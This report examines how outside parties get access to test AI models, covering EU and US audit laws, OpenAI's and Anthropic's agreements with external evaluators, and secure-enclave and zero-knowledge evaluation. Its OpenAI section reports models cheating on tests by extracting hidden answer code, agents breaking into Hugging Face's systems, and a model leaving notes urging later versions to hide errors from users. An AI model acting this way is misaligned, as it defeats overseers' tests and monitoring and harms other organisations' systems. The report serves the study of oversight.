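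None of this lets the Commission use Article 92 to access the insurer's fine-tuned model while the insurer stays below the threshold. National authorities enforce the Act's rules for most other AI systems and would normally oversee the insurer's drafting tool. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the rules for high-risk systems don't apply until 2 December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

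### State audit laws in the US

Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations (law firm Cooley, 2026). The insurer might have the revenue, but training Llama 3.3 took only about 6 × 10^24 calculations, and the fine-tuning added almost nothing.

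The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law and assesses its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for this, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. These materials could be very informative, but a compliance audit doesn't necessarily involve testing the model. The auditor must also follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules.

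In July, DLA Piper (2026) described the Illinois law as the only US AI law that required outside audits. On 10 September, California's governor signed another, which requires independent child-safety audits for operators of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

Two other California laws, signed a day earlier, regulate who may perform audits but don't require them. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, from 2029 auditors must register with the state if they assess the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. An executive order has since moved some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years and may not evaluate their own earlier work.

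A company that looks for the cause of puzzling refusals probably doesn't need to register. It might need to if the insurer also asked it to confirm that the insurer's controls meet California's rules on handling claims. If the company had designed those controls, the insurer would need a different auditor.

### What private testers can do

These laws give access to regulators and to auditors that a developer has to hire. They don't entitle the diagnostic company, an outside researcher or a customer with a rejected claim to examine anyone's model.

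| Tester | Source of access | What the tester can get |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission or its experts | AI Act | Up to everything the provider's employees can use |
| Auditor under the Illinois law | State law, from 2028 | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit |
| Auditor registered in California | Contract with the client, or another law that requires the audit | What that contract or law provides |
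| Diagnostic company | Contract with the insurer | What the insurer agrees to, within other companies' terms |
| Uninvited researcher | Public access, sometimes with a safe harbour | The public interface, or weights that anyone can download |

If the tester traces the fault to the base model, the insurer may also be able to complain to the EU's AI Office. Companies that build AI systems on a general-purpose model can do this if they believe its provider has broken the AI Act, and the Commission has opened a channel for such complaints, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The complaint must give reasons, so the test report could serve as evidence. But wrongful refusals alone don't show that Meta has broken the Act, and a complaint doesn't give the insurer access to Meta's training data. Missing documentation would be a stronger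 basis for a complaint, once Meta's deadline has passed.

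## OpenAI's outside assessors and the limits on their access

A handful of laboratories own and host the most advanced AI models, so groups that want to study these models have far less choice than a diagnostic company, which can look for another client if it dislikes the insurer's terms. OpenAI had no legal duty to give such groups access, and its dealings with them in 2026 show how much access they could negotiate.

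### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*. One of these groups, METR, a nonprofit that measures dangerous capabilities, examined GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI let METR query the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, and read the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a set-up guide for its coding agent, Codex, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. This access is close to AL1, the lowest level on Charnock and colleagues' scale.

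METR wanted to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

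| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

An upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, and METR considered none of these estimates robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared from its own tests.

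METR also drew some reassurance from incidents OpenAI had told it about, in which the model misbehaved and tried to conceal it. METR reasoned that a company able to catch these would probably also catch something worse, such as a model that systematically seeks power. But if a later model showed fewer faults, METR would worry that it had learned to hide them. Finding out whether it had would take deep access to the company's internal systems, which testers don't get in an ordinary pre-release evaluation.

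METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

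### Six days on site after the Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model library, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, went to OpenAI to investigate. Reuters reports that they planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

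The three assessors had six days, or at most 18 working days between them, and far too much material to read. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as much worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

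OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also revised its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, although they stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redaction decisions. An assessor can feel this pressure even if the model's owner never asks for a milder report.

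### From a promise to four agreements

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise, offering "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI said outside groups could assess its models during training as well as before release. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company had named no partner and set no access terms.

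Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, wanted access equivalent to an employee's. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argued that testing only the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, and the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

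On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the announcement, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises each firm's task. A dash in the table means neither ITPro nor Mother Jones gives the term.

| Assessor | Task | Models and records | Contact with staff | Duration | Publication |
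|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour | Employees approved by OpenAI | Four months | Two public reports, with possible redactions |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its tests and monitors missed | That run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | – | – | May publish findings |
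| Transluce | Find gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models and safety documents approved by OpenAI | Researchers approved by OpenAI | – | May publish findings |
| Goodfire | Monitor training runs and help to debug them by analysing model internals | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | – | – | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

OpenAI also said in general terms that assessors would be able to talk with its researchers and engineers, depending on what each evaluation needs. It has preliminarily agreed to another METR assessment, which would examine the monitors that watch its models.

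Apollo's six people have about 500 working days between them over four months, nearly 30 times what the Hugging Face investigators had. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. Its access suits its question reasonably well, because it can search the transcripts for misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed. But it can draw conclusions only about that run. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that the work will be less extensive than METR had proposed in October.

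Transluce's task is narrower still. If it finds no gaps in OpenAI's tests, that is only indirect evidence about the models. Goodfire is the only one of the four that focuses on the model's internals, and examining them can greatly improve the detection of familiar kinds of lie. But its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

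Neither ITPro nor Mother Jones reports who pays for the outside assessments, so readers can't tell from their coverage which assessors are "external" and which are "third-party" in Cen and Alur's sense.

### Apollo's terms

Apollo Research has published the most about its terms with OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a right to "meta-transparency", which lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it makes the company look bad. The agreement also limits Apollo to particular claims, models and periods.

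OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. If information is removed, Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

This rule is hard to apply when the same fact is both confidential and unfavourable. If a detail of OpenAI's reward system taught a model to hide its mistakes, OpenAI could plausibly call that detail a trade secret even if Apollo reasonably considered it the main finding. Apollo could still publish the conclusion and say that evidence is missing, but readers would have to trust Apollo without seeing that evidence.

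Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement, called an attestation. If an engineer told Apollo about a problem with the reward system, Apollo could look for evidence of it in the training records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

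These terms are better for the public than those for GPT-5.6 Sol, which let OpenAI block conclusions based on non-public information. An insurer and its tester could easily copy them. The tester's right to describe what it could not examine would be particularly useful, because such a description reveals no trade secrets and lets a regulator judge how much to trust a clean report.

### The dispute over scope

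In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". That part is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its responses, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

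Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. Chen said that the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open.

Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so an outsider can't judge who is right. They may partly be talking about different things, because OpenAI's announcement divides Apollo's work into two stages and describes the access for the first. Chen could be describing the access Apollo starts with, and Meinke the most it can get.

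In a memo, Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, judged the access insufficient and expected that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Talks were still going on when Nightingale made this forecast, and no source gives a date for Apollo's final report.

### Which conclusions the limits block

Apollo is supposed to assess four claims: that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Subversion here means a model trying to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or control mechanisms. The table lists items that Apollo or METR lacks or might not get.

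| Item | Conclusion the assessor can't draw without it |
|---|---|
| Other stages of training | Training as a whole did not encourage subversion |
| Other models | The findings apply beyond the models examined |
| Records of internal use that no monitor flagged | Models did not attempt subversion during internal use |
| Internal messages and free contact with staff | The records include every relevant incident that employees know about |
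| Training code and simulation tools | A particular part of training caused the behaviour |

Reinforcement learning is a sensible place to start because Apollo found in earlier work with OpenAI that models can increasingly favour their grader's preferences over users' instructions as this stage progresses. But finding no problems in one stage provides little evidence about the others.

The claim about internal use shows how much the choice of records matters. Suppose OpenAI's staff ran a million sessions with a model, its monitors flagged 500, and Apollo read all 500 without finding any subversion. Apollo would know nothing about the other 999,500. If it could also read 3,000 of those, chosen at random, and found no subversion, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the rate of subversion in the unflagged sessions at one in 1,000, or about 1,000 sessions.

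Whether this claim is true may also depend on which models and months the agreement covers. OpenAI has already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. That looks close to subversion, so a favourable finding about a later model would not show that OpenAI's models in general are free of it.

The claim about detectable reasoning may be hard to check for a different reason. If Apollo found no subversion in tests or in internal use, it would have no natural examples for testing whether the reasoning reveals subversion. It would have to rely on planted misbehaviour, which may be easier to detect.

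The last item in the table comes from METR's October proposal, which said assessors would ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. With these, an assessor could change one part of training, rerun it on a smaller scale and see whether a behaviour disappears. Transcripts alone can show only that the behaviour appeared at a certain point.

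### Employee-level access and OpenAI's case for less

Critics of the November agreements mostly compare them with what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx values talking to employees because they can point out what an assessor has missed.

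Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that the investigation is not independent because OpenAI has the final say on much of what it covers. Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees that practice falls short of what was promised, and said at the start that its pilot did not offer employee-level access.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and they can use a process to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their relevance to important safety claims.

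Confidentiality is a real concern, since an assessor who works at two laboratories could reveal one's methods to the other, even by accident. METR considers it very reasonable for developers to check reports for sensitive information. But confidentiality explains the redactions better than the limits on conversations, because Apollo already needs confirmation before publishing what employees say. OpenAI may still worry about what assessors would remember.

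Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI voluntarily chose credible groups, but he says they don't meet Altman's commitment. He seems right on both points. The agreements give outsiders more access than METR had in June, but the terms made public so far fall well short of an employee's access.

### Anthropic's two kinds of evaluator

In September, Anthropic named Accenture as its first evaluator, with the work led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and it has had a joint business group with Accenture since an agreement in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Faculty might well do careful work, but a critical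 report could put Accenture's wider business with Anthropic at risk, as well as the evaluation contract.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is quite different. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees got desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. It withholds a few categories of information, such as customer data, protected exchanges with lawyers and the architecture of its models, though it may share architectural details after internal approval when the stakes justify it.

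Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it considers the redactions excessive. To limit leaks, the team works separately even from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six |
| Scope | Roughly what internal risk teams can see | Agreed claims, models and periods |
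| Conversations | Staff encouraged to share information | Approved employees only |
| Grounds for withholding information | Listed categories | Technical feasibility, security, intellectual property |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information |

This weakens OpenAI's case, since Anthropic has similar secrets to protect and still agreed to broader access. However, the account of Anthropic's terms comes from Anthropic itself, whereas the account of OpenAI's terms comes from Apollo, an assessor. Critics can judge Anthropic's account better once METR reports how the arrangement worked in practice.

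Anthropic also says that evaluators should be independent, meaning they hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to fit this better than Accenture. Anthropic has a three-level system for its other partners, including Accenture and SecureBio, so Accenture does not have to get the same access as METR.

### Control over publication

Both companies had promised that assessors would control their own findings. Amodei said assessors should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what assessors could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some assessors seemed to have progressed, according to one of them.

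The companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides build a working relationship. If this applies to Faculty, the evaluator with the closest business ties to Anthropic would also have the least freedom to publish. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

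The laboratories had also discussed having their employees watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Employees might speak less freely if a colleague is listening. A ban on working at two laboratories would reduce leaks but also make the laboratories harder to compare, and few groups have the necessary skills. METR now has agreements with both companies, and its separate team at Anthropic is an alternative to such a ban.

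### Proposed standards

The White House accord that the laboratories signed in September lists independent evaluation among its four safety measures but doesn't specify how to carry it out. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed the evaluators' open letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Protection from retaliation matters because a laboratory can choose not to invite a critical assessor back. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their access has a downside.

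OpenAI's proposal overlaps with the letter. OpenAI wants laboratories and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing and to disclose methods and conflicts of interest. Assessors would be responsible for the findings, and laboratories would protect sensitive information. The main remaining disagreement is over how much access is enough and who decides what counts as sensitive.

METR's approach to investigating incidents is more specific about the evidence, which includes transcripts, interviews with employees and the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour. Anthropic's fixed categories for redaction could settle some arguments about secrecy in advance, but the two sides could still disagree about whether a particular fact belongs in a category. They could name a neutral expert to read the disputed passage under a confidentiality agreement and decide whether to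 publish it.

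## Tests in secure hardware that keep weights and test questions private

OpenAI and its assessors protect secrets by contract, so each side must trust the other to keep its word. For tests with a fixed set of questions, secure hardware can replace part of that trust.

Suppose a consumer group has written 1,000 claims letters and wants to test every insurer's model with them. If the group sends the letters through an insurer's interface, the insurer can read them and train its next model to answer them well. If the insurer hands over its weights instead, it risks losing control of its model. Customers who read the published score also can't check that the group used those letters, or that the insurer supplied the model it claims to use.

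Test questions often leak. Xu and colleagues, cited in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. Leaks can be accidental, for example if a host logs the questions and the logs end up in later training data. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that a developer may also want to keep its model's weights private, even from some of its own staff.

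### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is hardware that isolates a computation from the machine's operator. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. An operator who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

The tester also needs to know which software the enclave is running, because encryption wouldn't stop a program inside it from sending the letters to the insurer. Attestation provides this information. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate for it. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next, from the firmware up to the application. The chip then signs the list of hashes.

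Before sending any letters, the tester checks that a genuine chip signed the report. The report must also contain a random number that the tester has just supplied, so that nobody can reuse an old report. The tester then compares the hashes with the expected values. If the source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, the tester can work out those values independently. Otherwise, a hash shows only that the enclave is running some fixed program, not which one.

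The attestation report also contains a public key that the enclave has just created. The tester uses this key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave, so the host can't read messages in transit.

Testing in secure hardware still requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, which holds the certification keys and wrote some firmware that outsiders can't inspect. According to Trask and colleagues, the host and the manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantees.

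### From a rehearsal to a real model

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, first tried this with the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the partners used GPT-2, which anyone can download, in place of a private model, and five rows from a set of biology questions in place of private test data. They ran the test on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor in Microsoft's cloud.

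The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a call. Moving the files into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. The pilot also left the model's architecture visible to the researcher, which would be a problem for an owner who keeps it secret.

The first trial with weights and test questions that were actually secret followed in 2026. Google DeepMind announced it on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google keeps private. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it with questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks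 and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content.

The trial used one H100 with 80 GB of memory in Google's cloud. OpenMined's software, PySyft, handled the exchange in seven steps:

1. The owner gathers the weights and the code that runs the model, and the tester gathers the questions and the test code.
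2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
4. If necessary, they exchange mock versions of the model and the questions, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
5. Each side uploads its real files and code over an encrypted connection.
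6. Each reviews the other's code, possibly with secret parts blacked out, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to the party or parties they agreed on.

Blacked-out code could send the test questions to the owner, so PySyft checks it against a list of permitted functions. For example, the code may add two matrices but may not open a network connection.

### How much the trial relied on Google

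In the trial, this check was incomplete because Gemini's code used Google's own functions as well as those in public libraries, and replacing Google's functions would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knew it couldn't inspect or check all of the code and accepted the arrangement.

Google also owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the services that signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they can't rebuild the exact file that ran because the build requires private signing keys. Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or OpenMined, acknowledge that this requires more trust in Google.

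OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the replies. That seems right as a description of the design, which is better than a promise not to keep logs. But the proof that the questions were hidden from Google depends partly on Google. An insurer that rents an enclave from an unrelated cloud company would avoid most of this problem, provided that its model runs on public code, as its fine-tuned Llama should.

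### Speed and cost

Trask and colleagues put the enclave's overhead at less than 5%, but they take this figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article and give no running time or scores for the trial itself. The 2026 survey *LLMs in Cloud* identifies encrypted transfers between the CPU and GPU as the main bottleneck. The overhead should therefore be small when the weights stay on the GPU and only short texts move back and forth.

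Memory may be a bigger obstacle. At 140 GB, the insurer's 16-bit Llama wouldn't fit on the single processor used in the trial. The 4-bit version would fit, but the score would then apply only to that version.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, measured the cost of an enclave on Amazon hardware without a graphics processor. They ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. The table shows accuracy on one of them, MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

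| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take 15 hours in the enclave and about eight minutes on the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues say the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the graphics processor, but in their table that is the ratio for the ordinary processor. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. Little of the delay comes from the enclave, which was only 10% slower than the ordinary processor. It cost twice as much as the ordinary processor, mainly because it needed a larger machine.

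They expected a graphics processor with an enclave to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, still far more than 5%. Neither estimate comes from a measured audit.

People's time probably matters more for most audits. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data, and plans to use the results to help develop voluntary standards. An insurer's lawyers might approve a standard procedure much faster than a new one.

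### Proof for the reader

In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave also produces evidence for people who took no part in the test. It hashes the model and the test, including the test's code and questions. After the run, it signs a statement linking both hashes to the result and publishes the statement in a public log.

The reader can't learn the weights or the letters from the hashes. But if the consumer group retires its letters after two years and publishes them with the test code, anyone can compute the hash and confirm that the group used these letters for the score and didn't swap in easier ones afterwards.

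### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs, and it needs no special chip. The insurer first publishes a commitment to its weights, a value that binds it to those weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on a letter and publishes the reply with a proof that the committed weights produced it.

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying grids of numbers, and there is a quick way to check a multiplication without repeating it. Suppose the insurer claims that multiplying a grid with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) by one with rows (1, 2) and (3, 1) gives a grid with rows (5, 5) and (9, 4). The last number should be 3.

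The tester picks a random list, say (1, 1). Multiplying the second grid by it gives (3, 4), and multiplying the first grid by that gives (10, 12). Multiplying the claimed answer by (1, 1) gives (10, 13), so the claim is false. The check would have missed the error with the list (1, 0), but it almost never misses one when the list is drawn from a huge range of numbers. For grids with 8,192 rows and columns, this check needs about 2,700 times fewer multiplications than the full calculation.

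In this simple version, the tester sees the weights. A zero-knowledge system adds cryptography that lets the insurer prove that checks like this one hold for the committed weights without revealing them. The insurer has to do this for every step of the model, including steps that don't reduce easily to multiplication, such as the exp function used to turn logits into probabilities. Producing the proof therefore takes a lot of computation, even if checking it takes little. The systems also work with whole numbers, so the insurer would normally have to round the weights first, and the proof would apply to the rounded model.

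Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this approach was orders of magnitude slower than their own. If it were 100 times slower, 100,000 tokens would take about two months instead of 15 hours. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that zero-knowledge proofs and enclaves probably had to become more efficient and less burdensome before anyone could rely on them at scale.

A more basic problem for the consumer group is that the insurer sees the letters, because it has to run the model and produce the proof. The insurer committed to the weights beforehand, so it can't adjust the model for this test, but it can train the next model on the letters. Running the model on encrypted letters could in principle prevent that, but it would take even more computation.

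| | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Are the weights hidden from the tester? | Yes | Yes |
| Are the questions hidden from the owner? | Yes | No, unless combined with another method |
| What must a reader trust? | The chip's manufacturer and the software in the enclave | The mathematics and the proof software |
| Speed | Close to normal on a graphics processor, according to NVIDIA | Orders of magnitude slower, according to Schnabl and colleagues |

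A zero-knowledge proof therefore makes the most sense when the test questions are already public, the model is small and the reader doesn't want to trust a chip maker.

### Weaknesses in the hardware

Researchers have broken enclaves in several ways. In a side-channel attack, the operator infers secrets from clues such as timing or patterns in the encrypted memory. Other attacks use malicious interrupts (signals that make a processor stop what it is doing) or make the processor treat one piece of memory as two. Manufacturers can fix some of these flaws with new firmware. The attestation includes the firmware version, so the tester can refuse to send test questions to an outdated machine, but this doesn't protect against flaws that nobody has reported yet.

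Large models may leak information in new ways. When a model runs on a cluster of graphics processors, the timing of messages between the processors could reveal something about the model, according to the 2024 pilot.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, which makes results harder to fake but secrets easier to leak. Suppose each of three kinds of enclave has an independent 5% chance of being broken. Faking the same result on all three would require all three to be broken, and the chance of that is about 1 in 8,000. But the weights and letters are now in three places, and a single broken enclave can leak them. The chance that at least one is broken is 14%, compared with 5% for a single enclave. An insurer with a secret model might reasonably prefer one enclave.

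### The quality of the test

An enclave or a proof doesn't fix a bad test. If the consumer group's letters never mention storm damage, the signed result provides no evidence about storm claims. If the tester uses the wrong chat template, the attestation will confirm that the template ran but won't reveal the mistake.

MLCommons warns that a good result on AILuminate doesn't mean a model is safe, only that the benchmark has found no critical weakness. Its prompts differ from what real users send because experts write them to be clear and easy to assess. Keeping the questions secret prevents developers from training a model on them, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to notice any poor ones, so readers have to trust the tester's judgement.

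### The tested model and the deployed one

An insurer could submit a careful model to the enclave for testing and then give its customers a cheaper one. Schnabl and colleagues prevent this by running the deployed model in an enclave too. When that enclave starts, it fetches the signed test result, compares the hash in the result with the hash of the model it has loaded, and stops if they differ. Each reply to a customer includes a signed statement that links the reply to the tested model and its score.

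The insurer would have to pay for an enclave every day, including after the test ends. If it won't, an outsider can only compare replies statistically, as with other hosted models. The hash also doesn't cover anything the insurer adds around the model, such as a new system prompt or safety filter, unless the attested software includes it. These additions could change the drafts without changing the weights.

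Sometimes the owner has an honest reason to test a different version, such as a lack of memory. The enclave can then round the weights itself and sign a statement that the small model came from the large one. This proves the small model's origin, but the two may still behave differently. In the table above, the 4-bit model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit one, although differences in the set-up may account for part of that.

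Even a perfect match goes out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects some conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. It recommends stating the conditions under which each finding holds and treating the finding as expired when those conditions no longer apply. An insurer that fine-tunes its model every month would need a new test every month. The group could reuse the same letters because the insurer never sees them.

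### What the results can leak

The enclave protects only what stays inside it, so the amount of information that comes out matters. A score between 0 and 100 with two decimal places has about 10,000 possible values, so it can carry about 13 bits of information. A dishonest tester would need about 84 billion such scores to smuggle out the insurer's 140 GB of weights. But one bit is enough to reveal whether a particular customer's letter was in the training data. The insurer reviews the test code to look for such leaks.

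More detailed results can reveal more private information. In the Gemini trial, AVERI's staff received far more than a score, because they decrypted the model's replies and did the judging themselves. Log-probabilities could leak details of the model's architecture, as they do through an ordinary interface. Detailed results can also expose the tester's secrets. If the insurer received a separate score for each type of claim, it would learn which types the letters covered.

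### Looking for an unknown fault

Tinfoil (2026), a company with a commercial interest in enclaves, describes a similar design in which the auditor receives only the results of a computation that both sides agreed on. This suits a benchmark well but makes it hard to investigate a fault nobody understands yet. GPT-6 Astra made about a dozen calls in a typical audit of a stroke model and could choose each one based on earlier results. If agreeing on each call took 28 minutes, the time recorded in 2024, a dozen calls would take over five and a half hours, with both sides present throughout. Mock files help the tester write code that runs, but a mock model doesn't have the real model's faults.

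Debugging a test is also awkward, because if the model returns nonsense, the insurer can't look at the letters and the group can't look at the model.

The two sides could instead approve a tool, such as a program that accepts any letter, returns the reply only to the tester and stops after 10,000 letters. The tester could then explore freely without showing the insurer any letters. For work with activations, they could approve a program that trains a probe inside the enclave and releases only its accuracy. The insurer would have to accept that it can't predict what the tester will ask, and the limits on the output would have to be strict enough to protect the model whatever the tester asks.

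The insurer in this report also wants its model repaired, and secret test questions make that harder. From a score of 3% wrongful refusals, the insurer can learn that something is wrong but not which claims are affected. To help, the consumer group would have to hand over some of the letters the model got wrong, then write new ones to replace them in its private set.
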